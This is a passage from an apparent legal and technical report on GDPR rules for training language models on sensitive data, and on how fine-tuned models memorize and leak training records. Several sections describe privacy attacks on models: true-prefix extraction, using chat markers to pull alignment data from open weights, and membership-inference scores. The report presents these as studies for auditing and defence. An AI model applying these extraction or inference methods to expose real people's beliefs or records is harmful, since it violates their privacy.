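Developers collect most of the text for general-purpose models by scraping, that is, by using software to copy web pages automatically. They can't ask everyone who appears on those pages for consent, and the exception for data people have made public misses whatever somebody else wrote about them. Two technology lawyers set out the argument that such training can still be lawful: Moerel and Storm, in *Using special categories of data for training LLMs*. In outline, it runs as follows:

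1. A useful general model has to learn from text about people, and some of that text reveals their religion or politics.
2. No exception covers all of this text in advance.
3. Enforcing the prohibition in full would therefore amount to a ban on such models.
4. The CJEU avoided the same outcome for search engines by requiring them to check sensitive data only when somebody asks.
5. Model providers are in a similar position to search engines, because they also handle information that others have already published.

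They conclude that a provider may train on the text but must then delete or block a person's data in the model's outputs on request, unless an exception justifies keeping it.

In the search-engine case, *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), four people had asked Google to remove links from the results for their names. One link led to a newspaper article that identified one of them as a public relations officer of the Church of Scientology. Google refused, and the CNIL, the French privacy regulator, declined to intervene. The judges held that Article 9 applies to search engines, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". An operator has to check a page when someone asks it to remove a link, but it doesn't have to vet every page in advance, which the court's Advocate General had called "neither possible nor desirable". It may keep the link if the public's freedom of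 information justifies doing so.

Moerel and Storm are right that general models need text about people. A model trained without any mention of politicians' opinions could not answer basic questions about politics. Their claim that strict enforcement would amount to a ban, by forcing providers to filter out all names, is less certain. Developers could keep the many statements that politicians and clergy publish about their own beliefs and filter out many of the most revealing sources about everyone else. Some sensitive text would still get through, and training on it would still be unlawful on a literal reading of the law.

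The comparison with search engines is the weakest part of the argument. When Google removes a link, the article no longer appears in a search for the person's name, but a model may still hold information after its provider blocks an answer, and may reveal it when the question is worded differently. People can also search for their own name and see what comes up, but they cannot list everything a model might write about them. Defenders can fairly reply that search engines also copy and index pages long before anyone complains, and the CJEU did not forbid that. But a search engine leads readers to a source they can check, whereas a model may state someone's supposed religion without a source.

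The argument also gives little support for training on data about people like participant 417. Moerel and Storm distinguish public figures, who must accept reporting on many aspects of their lives, from everybody else. They question whether providers have any legitimate interest in including personal data about private people in a model's outputs.

### The Cologne decision and the regulators

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne accepted a version of the argument in May 2025. A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, had asked it to stop Meta's announced plan to train its AI on public posts by adult users in Europe. The judges found that Meta had a legitimate interest in training on varied European data. They gave weight to its safeguards, which included removing phone and credit card numbers, and to the six weeks that users had to object. Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne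 backs Meta's AI training* (2025) gives a law firm's approving account of the decision.

The judges held that users who reveal their beliefs in a public profile or comment have manifestly made that sensitive data public. For posts about somebody else, they relied on search-engine law. According to Freshfields, they cited the CJEU's 2014 *Google Spain* ruling, although the idea that a check can wait for a request comes from *GC*. They reasoned that Article 9 does not bar training that targets nobody in particular, and that people who object must ask for removal.

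This reasoning about targets is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's ruling on Facebook that the prohibition applies even if a company is not looking for sensitive information. The Cologne judges also relied on a recital of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, which states that developers need large amounts of data. But that recital is about copyright, and the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force. The judges were also deciding on an injunction, under the standards for such proceedings, and their decision does not bind courts in other countries.

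Even if the Cologne judges were right, their reasoning would not apply to most personal value data. They stressed that Meta's training data was unstructured and not organised around individual users, whereas a dataset like PRISM links every rating to a participant's profile.

Regulators started from a much stricter position. Moerel and Storm describe a May 2024 report in which an EDPB task force on ChatGPT wanted developers to filter out sensitive data during collection or immediately afterwards, before training. The Dutch authority went further. It considered scraping almost always unlawful, and accepted scraping special-category data only with explicit consent or if the person had manifestly made the data public.

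The EDPB has since moved closer to the developers' position. In *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping*, a draft published for consultation in July 2026, the board accepts that *GC* "can be relevant" when a company collects sensitive data incidentally and some of it remains. Unlike Moerel and Storm, the EDPB says the developer must take measures to prevent both the collection and the spread of such data, and must examine case by case whether the ruling applies. So a developer cannot scrape everything and wait for complaints. This seems a sensible compromise, because most people will never learn that a model was trained on a post about them.

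Suppose participant 417 wrote about their faith on a public blog under their own name. A developer who scrapes the blog can plausibly rely on the exception for data that a person has made public. If 417's sister posts that 417 has left the religious group, the developer cannot use that exception and depends on the argument from *GC*. A developer who selects the group's online forum to teach a model how the group's members think cannot call the collection incidental, and therefore needs an ordinary exception for every post.

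### The proposed exception for incidental data

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to settle the question by amending the GDPR, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agree on a text. The draft would add an exception for sensitive data in AI training and a separate rule naming AI as a possible legitimate interest under Article 6. The table shows how both provisions have changed.

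| Date and body | Exception for sensitive data | Rule on legitimate interests |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025, Commission | Covers leftover data that the developer does not need | New Article 88c, with an unconditional right to object |
| February 2026, EDPB and European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) | Needs a clearer scope | Unnecessary, but needs clear safeguards if it stays |
| April 2026, Council presidency | Only "incidental and residual" processing | Deleted |
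| October 2026, Council | No deliberate collection | Back as Article 88bis, with the GDPR's ordinary right to object |

Under the draft wording in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (February 2026), developers would have to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data. If they still found some in a dataset or in the model itself, they would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model, they would have to stop the data from shaping outputs or reaching third parties. In their Joint Opinion 2/2026, the EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, asked for clarity on how far the exception reaches, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

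Cyprus, which then held the presidency of the Council of the EU and drafted the governments' compromises, took up that request in April. It limited the exception to developers who end up with sensitive data without setting out to process it. It also deleted Article 88c. The Council explained in its April note that the article added nothing because regulators had already confirmed that AI developers may rely on legitimate interests. Several governments also objected to including a rule for one technology in a law meant to apply to all technologies, and doubted that developers could honour an unconditional right to object.

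Six months later, after Ireland had taken over the presidency, the governments put the rule back. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes the position they agreed on 21 October. Training data may contain sensitive data only incidentally and as a remainder, never through deliberate collection. A company that finds such data must delete it. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The position also replaces the unconditional right to object with the ordinary one, under which people must give reasons that relate to their own situation and a company can refuse if it has compelling grounds.

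The privacy group noyb, which Schrems founded, attacked the deal two days later. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The group argues that companies would automatically have a legitimate interest in training on anything they hold, including chats and posts from decades ago and data about people who were never their customers. It considers the safeguards empty because the rights and duties they mention would apply anyway. It also complains that the Commission did not assess the effects on fundamental rights.

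Some of this goes too far. KIberblick points out that the legal basis to which the new article refers still requires a balancing of interests. That balancing could still go against a company. But noyb has a point that the emphasis matters, because a regulator will find it harder to stop a company once the law names AI training as a legitimate interest. The objection that the safeguards add little is also much the same as the presidency's own reason for deleting the article in April.

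Supporters of the Digital Omnibus argue mainly that it would lower costs and make the law more certain. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister for European affairs, who expects the package to reduce compliance costs and increase innovation while keeping existing policy goals. The argument has some merit, since a developer today must choose between the Cologne judges' view and the Dutch regulator's. Some supporters doubt that the new wording will help. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) predicts that the same authorities would read the new exemptions as narrowly as the old ones.

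Not all compliance professionals favour the reform, even though it might reduce their paperwork. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, in which 64% opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent. The sample is small and covers only one industry, but that industry does not usually campaign for stricter privacy rules.

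None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb counts Germany among the supporters. KIberblick explains that Germany objected mainly to weak protection of trade secrets, so it may not have opposed the AI rule. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions start only after that.

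### Why data collected to teach values is not incidental

The new exception almost certainly won't cover developers of value datasets. Under a recital in the February text, it does not apply if the developer needs the sensitive data for its purpose. Such a developer must use one of the existing exceptions, such as explicit consent. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a discussion note from the same day, describes the exception as being for a controller that "does not aim to process" sensitive data. The October position keeps this idea by ruling out deliberate collection.

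A practical test is whether the project still makes sense without the sensitive data. A developer might scrape a million posts to teach a model everyday English, and 10,000 of them might reveal somebody's religion or politics (all figures are illustrative). If a filter catches 95% of those, the developer loses almost nothing, and the 500 left are a remainder in the ordinary sense of the word. In the invented study, every prompt states the participant's religion, so a perfect filter would remove all 60,000 training examples. If the researchers rewrote the prompts to leave religion out, they would still have to delete the answers about religion and politics, which are what they set out to study.

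The duties attached to the exception lead to the same conclusion. A developer must try to avoid collecting sensitive data and must delete any it finds. Researchers who ask 1,000 people what they believe about God are collecting sensitive data deliberately, so they cannot meet the first duty.

The exception depends on whether the developer needs the data, not on whether it is interested in the individual. The developer may want participant 417's religion only to help the model learn how groups of people answer, as is true of most statistics. That is a good reason to limit what the model learns about each person, but the model can learn how a group answers only from its members' answers. Participant 417's religious group has just 20 members in the study, so each member's answers matter.

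Preference data is less clear-cut. Zhang and colleagues designed Community Alignment to capture people's values, so the sensitive part of that data is deliberate. But a company that collects thumbs-up ratings to improve its chatbot's spelling and tone can also learn sensitive things that it did not seek and does not need, for example when a user approves of a reply about prayer.

That can change later without any new data. Suppose the same company searches its old chats for conversations about faith to make the chatbot better for religious users. The company now needs the sensitive content, and the leftover data it should have deleted has become its training set. It would need another exception before it starts, most obviously explicit consent.

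Releasing a model's weights causes a further difficulty, even for data that really is incidental. A developer that can't delete the data must keep it out of the model's outputs. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can filter the replies, but researchers who release the weights can't enforce a filter, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without it.

The October position may help some developers in another way. KIberblick reports a new article along the lines of *EDPS v SRB*, under which pseudonymised data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify anyone in it. A company that receives the invented study's table without the list of names might then need neither a legal basis nor an exception. But if the company passes the data to someone who can identify the participants, the GDPR applies again.

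### The separate exception for detecting bias

The AI Act contains its own exception, which people sometimes confuse with the proposed one. The original version allowed providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to process special-category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For example, to check whether such software treats members of a religious group unfairly, someone has to know which applicants belong to that group. Providers had to show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They also had to restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they had corrected the bias.

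The Commission proposed widening this exception in November 2025, in the part of the Digital Omnibus on the AI Act. According to Freshfields, a new Article 4a would extend it from high-risk systems to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, with safeguards. The article relies on the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest. The EDPB and the EDPS asked for strict limits. Governments and Parliament dealt with the AI Act first. Those amendments have been in force since July 2026, while the changes to the GDPR are still under negotiation.

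A developer might try to use this exception for value data by calling the secular lean of leading models a bias and describing training on devout users' answers as a correction. Measuring that lean with a small, well-guarded test set is close to the exception's purpose, but training a general chatbot on thousands of people's beliefs is much further from it. The AI Act addresses bias that threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, or that leads to unlawful discrimination, and a secular tone in gift suggestions rarely does any of these.

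The original safeguards would also be difficult to meet. After testing a hiring system for bias, a developer can delete the test data and keep the corrected system. But if a developer trains a model on 417's answers, deleting the table removes the data only if the model has not retained it.

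## Memorization and extraction of training answers

Each of 417's answers changed the model's weights slightly during training, but it may not be possible to recover those answers from the model. Researchers test for memorization in several ways, and the tests can give very different results for short answers like 417's.

### Verbatim, extractable and counterfactual memorization

Verbatim memorization means that a model reproduces a passage of its training data word for word. In practice, researchers accept a near match. For example, *AI Safety* (Savine, 2024), a thesis on memorization in fine-tuned models, describes a rule that counts a passage as memorized if the longest stretch it shares with the model's output is at least a chosen fraction of the length of the shorter text.

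Extractable memorization also takes into account how somebody gets the passage out. A passage is extractable if the model completes it once somebody supplies the beginning. Since models usually pick their words partly at random, a single failed attempt proves little. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, use a definition that counts attempts. A passage qualifies if n independent attempts have a probability of at least p of producing it at least once. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, this requires

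$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}$$

If a model outputs a phone number once in a hundred attempts, 230 attempts give a 90% chance of extracting it, and a simple program can send that many. The definition doesn't work for multiple-choice answers, though, because a model that has memorized nothing and picks at random among four letters has a better than 90% chance of giving the right one within nine attempts.

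Counterfactual memorization avoids this problem by comparing models that trained on an example with models that didn't:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\left[M(A(S), x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\left[M(A(S'), x)\right]$$

Here x is the example and A is the training procedure. S is a random selection of the training data that includes x, and S′ is one that leaves it out. M measures performance on x, for instance the probability that the model gives the right answer. 𝔼 is an average over many selections and training runs. The formula takes the expected performance on x when x was in the training data and subtracts the expected performance when it was not.

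Suppose the model gives participant 417's actual answer to a question about euthanasia 70% of the time after training with 417's data, and 62% of the time after training without it (illustrative figures). Then 8 percentage points are due to 417's data. The other 62 come from what the base model had already learned and from participants who resemble 417, including the other 19 members of the religious group. Someone who downloads the released model sees only the 70% and cannot tell how much of it is due to 417's data. Even if 417's data were perfectly deleted, the model would still give the same answer 62% of the time.

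For an erasure request, training "without" 417 has to mean leaving out all 60 answers. If the researchers left out only the answer on euthanasia, 417's answers on religion and medicine would still make the model more likely to give that answer, and the measured difference would probably be too small.

A stricter measure, contextual memorization, compares the model's result on an example with the best result reached at any stage of training without that example. If the model trained without 417's data had peaked at 66% before falling to 62%, only 4 of the 8 points would count. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the counterfactual measure as flagging potential privacy risks earliest, so the counterfactual measure is the better choice for sensitive answers.

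### Why fine-tuning data is exposed

During pretraining, a model processes so much text that a single passage usually has little effect. Savine notes that models trained on datasets this large are almost as accurate on new text as on their training text. Fine-tuning datasets are far smaller, and developers usually train on them several times.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, observed the effect of these repeated passes on the preference datasets PRISM and Community Alignment. They trained models to predict which of two replies a participant had chosen. Accuracy on unseen participants' choices was highest after one pass through the data, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for Community Alignment. After three passes it had fallen to 63% and 69%, while the error on the training data dropped sharply with each new pass. The later passes therefore fitted the models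 more closely to the choices in the training data without improving their predictions for other people. The researchers trained past the first pass deliberately to study memorization, but a developer who doesn't check accuracy on new data could easily do the same by accident.

Fine-tuning data also tends to contain many records about the same person. In the invented study, 417's age, region and religion appear at the start of 60 prompts, so the model processes them 180 times in three passes, but each answer only three times. However, the training program adjusts the weights to make the answers more likely, while the profile is only part of the prompt. Experiments on other kinds of personal data have tested both situations.

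### How repetition makes details recoverable

Most of these experiments use the true-prefix test. The tester gives the model the text that immediately preceded a fact in the training data and checks whether the model continues with the fact. The method goes back to 2021, when Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of verbatim training passages, some of them rare and sensitive, from a language model.

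The tester has to know the preceding text, which is difficult for a private medical record but much easier for a survey. Many survey questions are public, and anyone who knows respondent 417's age, region and religion could write the rest of the prompt. They would also need its format, but researchers often publish that so that others can use the model.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how often a detail must appear before this test recovers it. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each preceded by a short passage, to a fine-tuning dataset of 75,000 other examples. Some appeared once and others up to 50 times. They trained LoRA adapters for four small models, with three passes through the data, and repeated the training three times. They counted an address or number as recovered if it appeared in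 the model's most likely continuation. The table gives the average share recovered from each model.

| Model | Once | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times | 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.8% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

A model is unlikely to guess an email address letter by letter, so a correct one is good evidence of memorization. Each column covers different addresses and numbers, which could have differed in difficulty. To rule this out, the researchers trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 addresses and numbers at every level of repetition. The extraction rate rose from 0% at one appearance to 36% at five and 90% at ten.

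These figures depend heavily on how the developer trains the model, so they offer limited reassurance for 417, each of whose answers appears only once. In a second set of runs, the researchers used the settings that made each model best at its ordinary tasks. Gemma-3-1B then reproduced an average of 29.8% of the details that had appeared only once, with a standard deviation of 20.4 points across three runs. VaultGemma-1B, which had earlier reproduced nothing even when details appeared ten times, reproduced 95.8%. Its makers had limited how much it could learn from any one passage during its initial training, but that protection doesn't cover data that somebody else adds later.

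The number of appearances at which a model starts to leak also varies by chance. In the first set of runs, LLaMA-3.2-1B began to leak at two appearances in some runs and only at five in others, with the same data and settings. A developer who finds no leaks in one model therefore can't assume that the next version will be equally safe.

It is also hard to predict which details a model will reproduce. The researchers ranked the planted details by the model's error on them, expecting those with low error to be most at risk. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.69 at identifying the details that the models reproduced. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, stopped all the extraction they observed but made the models less accurate. All four models had only one or two billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently.

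### Details that appear only in the prompt

Noor and colleagues trained their models to produce the private details. A patient's name in a medical record, by contrast, is usually part of the model's input and irrelevant to the output the developer wants. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models memorize such names anyway. The largest private dataset in the study was 26,306 German discharge summaries from a Munich hospital. The researchers trained models to write each patient's follow-up plan, then gave them the 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) that came before a name in the original record.

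A one-billion-parameter Llama model recovered one name after it was fine-tuned on the records, the same number as before. When the researchers also supplied the first letter of the name, correct completions rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after. But the number of different names stayed at 15, so the increase came from the model repeating a few names more often.

Larger models completed more names correctly, but again not necessarily because of the records. Without the extra letter, Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights completed 51 names correctly before fine-tuning and 40 afterwards. The records were private, so the 51 correct names presumably reflect common surnames and clues in the surrounding text. Anyone who tested only the fine-tuned model would have reported 40 leaked names. Fine-tuning also made little difference on a synthetic collection of financial documents, with 3,402 correct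 completions before and 3,601 after.

After fine-tuning on the discharge summaries, the small Llama model gave the true names noticeably higher probabilities, even where it didn't write them out, which suggests that it retained some information about them. Some of the increase may come from the model adapting to the style of German medical records. Szep and colleagues also tried several more elaborate prompting methods and concluded that the true-prefix test gives roughly a lower bound on what an attacker can recover.

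How often a name occurred in these records explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when the researchers made each weight update about ten times larger. Szep and colleagues suspect that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than its frequency. That would also explain why Noor and colleagues found such a strong effect of repetition, since their models had to produce the repeated detail as the correct answer.

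417's data includes both kinds of text. The researchers train the model to produce the answers, like the email addresses. The profile appears only in the prompt, like the patients' names, but 417's religion helps predict the answers, whereas a patient's name doesn't help predict the right treatment. If Szep and colleagues are right about usefulness, the religion is at greater risk than a name in a header would be.

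They also compared four defences: differential privacy; unlearning, which lowers the probability of chosen names after training; a similar penalty applied during training; and DPO, with the original text as the rejected reply and a version with the names masked as the preferred one. In repeated runs with the small Llama model on the discharge summaries, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 45.6 correct completions when the tester supplied the first letter. Differential privacy reduced this to 27.3, unlearning to 29.0 and DPO to 31.0. The number of different names barely changed, from 14 to between 13 and 14.

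The penalty during training backfired. In the one run reported for this dataset, the model completed 142 different names, compared with 15 after ordinary fine-tuning. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, DPO worked far better than the other defences, cutting correct completions from 48 to 3, while there were 50 with differential privacy. These figures also come from single runs. A defence that worked on one model may not work on another, so developers have to test it on their own.

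### Differences between weights and between languages

Some parts of a model seem to memorize more than others. Savine fine-tuned LLaMA-2 on reports of drug side effects and adapted different groups of weights in its attention mechanism, which relates each word to the words before it. Adapting the value and output weights, which determine what information the model takes from earlier words, led to more memorization than adapting the query and key weights, which determine which earlier words matter.

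Developers could in theory protect participants by not training the value weights. But Savine also cites earlier results for GPT-3 in which adapting the query and value weights together gave the best performance, so the weights that memorize most may also be among the most useful to train. Developers who know which group of weights memorizes more still can't tell from that which of its millions of numbers to change to remove participant 417's answers.

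Savine found that larger adapters memorized more, with diminishing returns. When Szep and colleagues made an adapter eight times larger, the total number of names the model reproduced did not increase, but the number of different names did. For a dataset about many people, that is still worse, because more of them are affected.

Savine also reports that models memorize more of the text that is easy for them to predict after fine-tuning. This is less informative than it sounds, because text can be easy to predict either when the model has memorized it or when it was predictable from the start.

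Most experiments on memorization use English text, so their results may not apply to multilingual datasets like Community Alignment. In *The Model's Language Matters*, Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025) fine-tuned small models on 10,000 medical sentences in English, Spanish, French and Italian. They then prompted each model with the first few words of a text and counted how many different training passages it reproduced. With five-word prompts, the English model reproduced fewer than 1,000 passages, the French about 1,200, the Spanish over 6,000 and the Italian over 8,000. With longer prompts, the Italian figure rose above 13,000.

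The researchers attribute these gaps to the structure of the languages, such as how repetitive their sentences are, but they used a different pretrained model for each language, so the gaps may come from the models instead. The languages also ranked differently on their other tests. For a counterfactual measure of memorization, they trained a separate set of models to classify texts by length. Most texts scored close to zero in every language, but about 5% to 8% of the English and Italian texts showed measurable memorization, and French had a few extreme cases.

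Szep and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training a single model on synthetic financial documents in seven languages. Extraction rates were highest for English and Spanish and lowest for Italian, German and Swedish, but the differences were typically two to four percentage points. Language therefore probably has some effect, but a developer shouldn't assume that an Italian participant is at much greater risk than an English one.

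### Extracting preference data

A preference dataset contains conversations as well as choices, and a model could memorize either. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) showed that conversations and exercises from the later stages of training can be easy to extract. Chat models learn to recognise special markers that show where a user's turn begins, and developers normally introduce these markers only in the later stages. When the researchers gave OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion weights, only the opening markers, it produced text that closely resembled its later training data. In one case, it reproduced an arithmetic question with the same correct answer but different wrong options.

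The developers of OLMo 2 have published its training data, so the researchers could check for memorization. They found hardly any when they looked for near-identical strings of characters, but far more when they used a program that compares the meaning of texts. They estimate that matching strings would have missed at least nine-tenths of the memorization. The attack requires control over the markers, which companies don't normally give to users of closed chatbots. Anyone who downloads a model's weights has that control, so the attack would work on the model in the invented study.

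The test on OLMo 2 covered 939,000 example conversations and exercises, but not the 378,000 comparisons that its developers later used for preference training. The researchers' method of matching texts would also need changes before it could be used safely for beliefs. Two statements about abortion can share nearly all their words and take opposite sides, so a program that overlooks small differences could count one as a copy of the other.

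Verhoeven and colleagues came closest to measuring the memorization of people's views. They studied reward models, which developers use to score possible replies and train chatbots toward those people like. For both PRISM and Community Alignment, they trained 25 reward models and excluded each participant's data from five of them. They compared how confidently the models picked a participant's preferred reply with and without that participant in the training data. Because they removed all of a person's choices together, their comparison is the kind needed for an erasure request.

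High counterfactual scores were rare because the models could predict most choices without having seen them. For PRISM, the scores depended mostly on which chatbot had written each reply and how strongly the participant preferred one over the other. Religion made little difference in PRISM, and neither did political orientation in Community Alignment. Choices from conversations about values or controversial subjects scored slightly lower than those from conversations on any subject.

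This result is mildly reassuring for participants, but less so for someone like participant 417. Sikh participants contributed only 0.23% of the PRISM comparisons and Hindu participants 0.33%, so the results are weak evidence about small religious groups. Each participant was left out of only five training runs, which makes the individual scores imprecise. The researchers measured how well a model ranks two replies and did not try to recover anyone's beliefs from it.

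In Community Alignment, the models had memorized more about participants with at most a secondary education, although the models were not given participants' education levels. Almost all of these participants had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and the models had learned something distinctive in their prompts and choices. Models could presumably also learn what is distinctive in the prompts and choices of a religious group.

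Little other work covers preference data. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) cites earlier research in which memorized text persisted through preference training. It also cites research on detecting whether particular preference data was in the training set, which is a different problem from recovering what somebody chose.

### Telling memorization from a good guess

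A correct output proves memorization only if the model could not easily have guessed it. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives the example of a model that completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". The sentence may well be in the training data, but the name is such a common placeholder that the model could have produced it anyway. The paper also re-examines passages that earlier methods would have labelled as memorized by the largest Llama and OPT models tested, and finds that between 55% and 90% of them are consistent with common wording.

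The counterfactual measure would resolve such cases, but it requires retraining the model. Tiwari and colleagues propose a test that needs only the finished model. The test divides the probability of a continuation after its true opening by the average probability of the same continuation after other openings drawn at random from the training data. A high ratio means the continuation is specific to that opening. In a trial with 50 passages and small models, the ratio correlated fairly well (0.71) with the counterfactual measure.

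The test would mislead the researchers in the invented study. Suppose the model gives 417's answer on euthanasia a 70% probability after 417's profile, but only 10% on average after other participants' profiles. The ratio is 7, which looks like strong evidence of memorization. But a model trained without 417 would give that answer a 62% probability after 417's profile, for a ratio of about 6. Most of the link between the profile and the answer comes from what the model learned about similar people.

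The reverse can happen when 417 disagrees with the group. On another yes-or-no question, the model might give 417's answer 40% of the time after training with 417's data and 5% without it (these figures are also illustrative). The data then adds 35 percentage points, over four times as many as for euthanasia. But a test that uses only the model's most likely answer would count the euthanasia answer as extracted and miss this one. People who dissent from their own community may also be harmed the most if others find out.

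Researchers who want to measure an effect of 8 points have to train many models, because chance alone makes one run differ from the next. If the probability of 417's answer has a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, then with 20 runs that include 417 and five that don't, the numbers that Verhoeven and colleagues used, the standard error of the difference is

$$10 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{5}} = 5 \text{ points}$$

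An effect of 8 points is only 1.6 times this error, so it could easily be chance. With 13 runs of each kind, it would be about twice the error, the usual minimum for taking a result seriously. The same 26 runs could test all 1,000 participants if each run left out a different random half of them. This is practical for a small model but takes a lot of compute for a large one, and training on half the data may itself change how much a model memorizes.

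### How far the results apply to beliefs

The evidence on extraction comes from email addresses, phone numbers, names, medical sentences and exercises. None of these experiments measured how much more often a fine-tuned language model gives a person's own religious or political answers because it trained on them. Whether the evidence applies to such answers depends mostly on the format in which a dataset records them.

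Extraction rates for email addresses can't be used as estimates for lettered survey answers. An email address is long and almost unique, so a correct one can be traced to its source. Thousands of people may have given the same lettered answer, and a model can often infer it from the rest of a person's profile. A high rate of correct answers would therefore prove little about memorization without a comparison model that wasn't trained on those answers.

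But memorization could also be worse for survey answers, because many of one person's answers may express the same conviction. The 60 answers from 417 are all different, so each counts as appearing once by the standard of Noor and colleagues. Yet if 417 refuses in twenty different dilemmas to sacrifice one person to save others, the model trains on that conviction twenty times in different words. Noor and colleagues repeated identical passages, so they didn't test whether twenty variations have the same effect as twenty copies. The variations probably have at least part of that effect, since training moves the weights in a similar direction each time.

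The extraction results apply most directly to free text, such as the belief statements in PRISM, the written explanations in Community Alignment and the interviews that Park and colleagues collected. If a model trained on such an interview reproduced several sentences about how someone lost their faith, guessing would be a very unlikely explanation. Developers who train on such text can use the true-prefix test unchanged, ideally running it on the original model as well. They should treat any long match that appears only after fine-tuning as a leak.

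## Learning a person's views without recovering their words

Someone who cannot get a model to reproduce a participant's answers may still find out what that participant believes. Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a record or person was in its training data, and it relies on traces that the person's own data left in the model. Attribute inference means guessing a personal characteristic, such as a political view, from other information about the person. It does not need those traces, so it also works on people whose data was not used for training.

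### How a membership test works

The tester starts with a record, such as a paragraph that somebody wrote, and measures how well the fine-tuned model predicts it. Some texts are easy for any model to predict, so the tester also measures how well a reference model predicts the same record. The usual reference is the base model from before fine-tuning. The score for record x is

$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

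A high score means that fine-tuning made the record much more likely. The tester chooses a threshold and counts every record that scores above it as part of the training data.

In an illustrative case, the base model gives 417's answer on euthanasia a probability of 45% and the released model gives it 70%, for a score of 0.44. 417's cousin belongs to the same religious group and holds the same view but never took part in the study. Given the cousin's age and region, the released model gives that answer a probability of 60%, for a score of 0.29. The cousin's score is well above zero because the model learned from the group's 20 participants how its members tend to answer. A single lettered answer is therefore a poor membership test. Longer texts work better because small differences add up over many words.

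Finding out that 417 took part in the invented study reveals little about 417's religion, since only 2% of the participants belong to that religious group. But suppose a political party fine-tunes a chatbot on emails from its members. Anyone whose email was in the training data is almost certainly a member, even if the email is about parking. An employer with a copy of that email could use a membership test to learn the writer's politics. The test result would be special-category data under the *OT* ruling because the employer can deduce a political opinion from it.

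### How many members the tests detect

A test is of little use if it also flags many non-members. Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate (the share of members the test detects) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags). At a false-positive rate of 1%, random guessing detects 1% of members.

A model's average error over a whole text is a weak signal of whether the text was used in fine-tuning. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Du and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 10,000 educational texts. Fine-tuning reduced the error per token by an average of 0.393 for these texts and 0.331 for similar texts that the model had not seen. The largest reductions were on specialist terms common in both sets, so they did not help distinguish the two. The researchers then compared the model before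 and after fine-tuning over many short stretches of each text, and counted the stretches that suggested the text had been used. Across eleven datasets, this method detected an average of 14.6% of the fine-tuning texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier test.

In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) looked only at the words that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. Even at these positions, training usually makes the correct word somewhat more likely. Their score divides the sum of the increases in the correct words' likelihood by the sum of the decreases. They tested it on 128-token passages from news articles, after training each model by updating either all its weights or only a LoRA adapter. The table gives the share of training passages detected at a false-positive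 rate of 1%.

| Model | All weights trained | LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 99.0% | 17.6% |

Training an adapter leaves fewer traces of the training data, but it does not guarantee privacy. On a different collection of news texts, the same test detected 46.7% of training-set members after Llama-2-7B was trained with an adapter.

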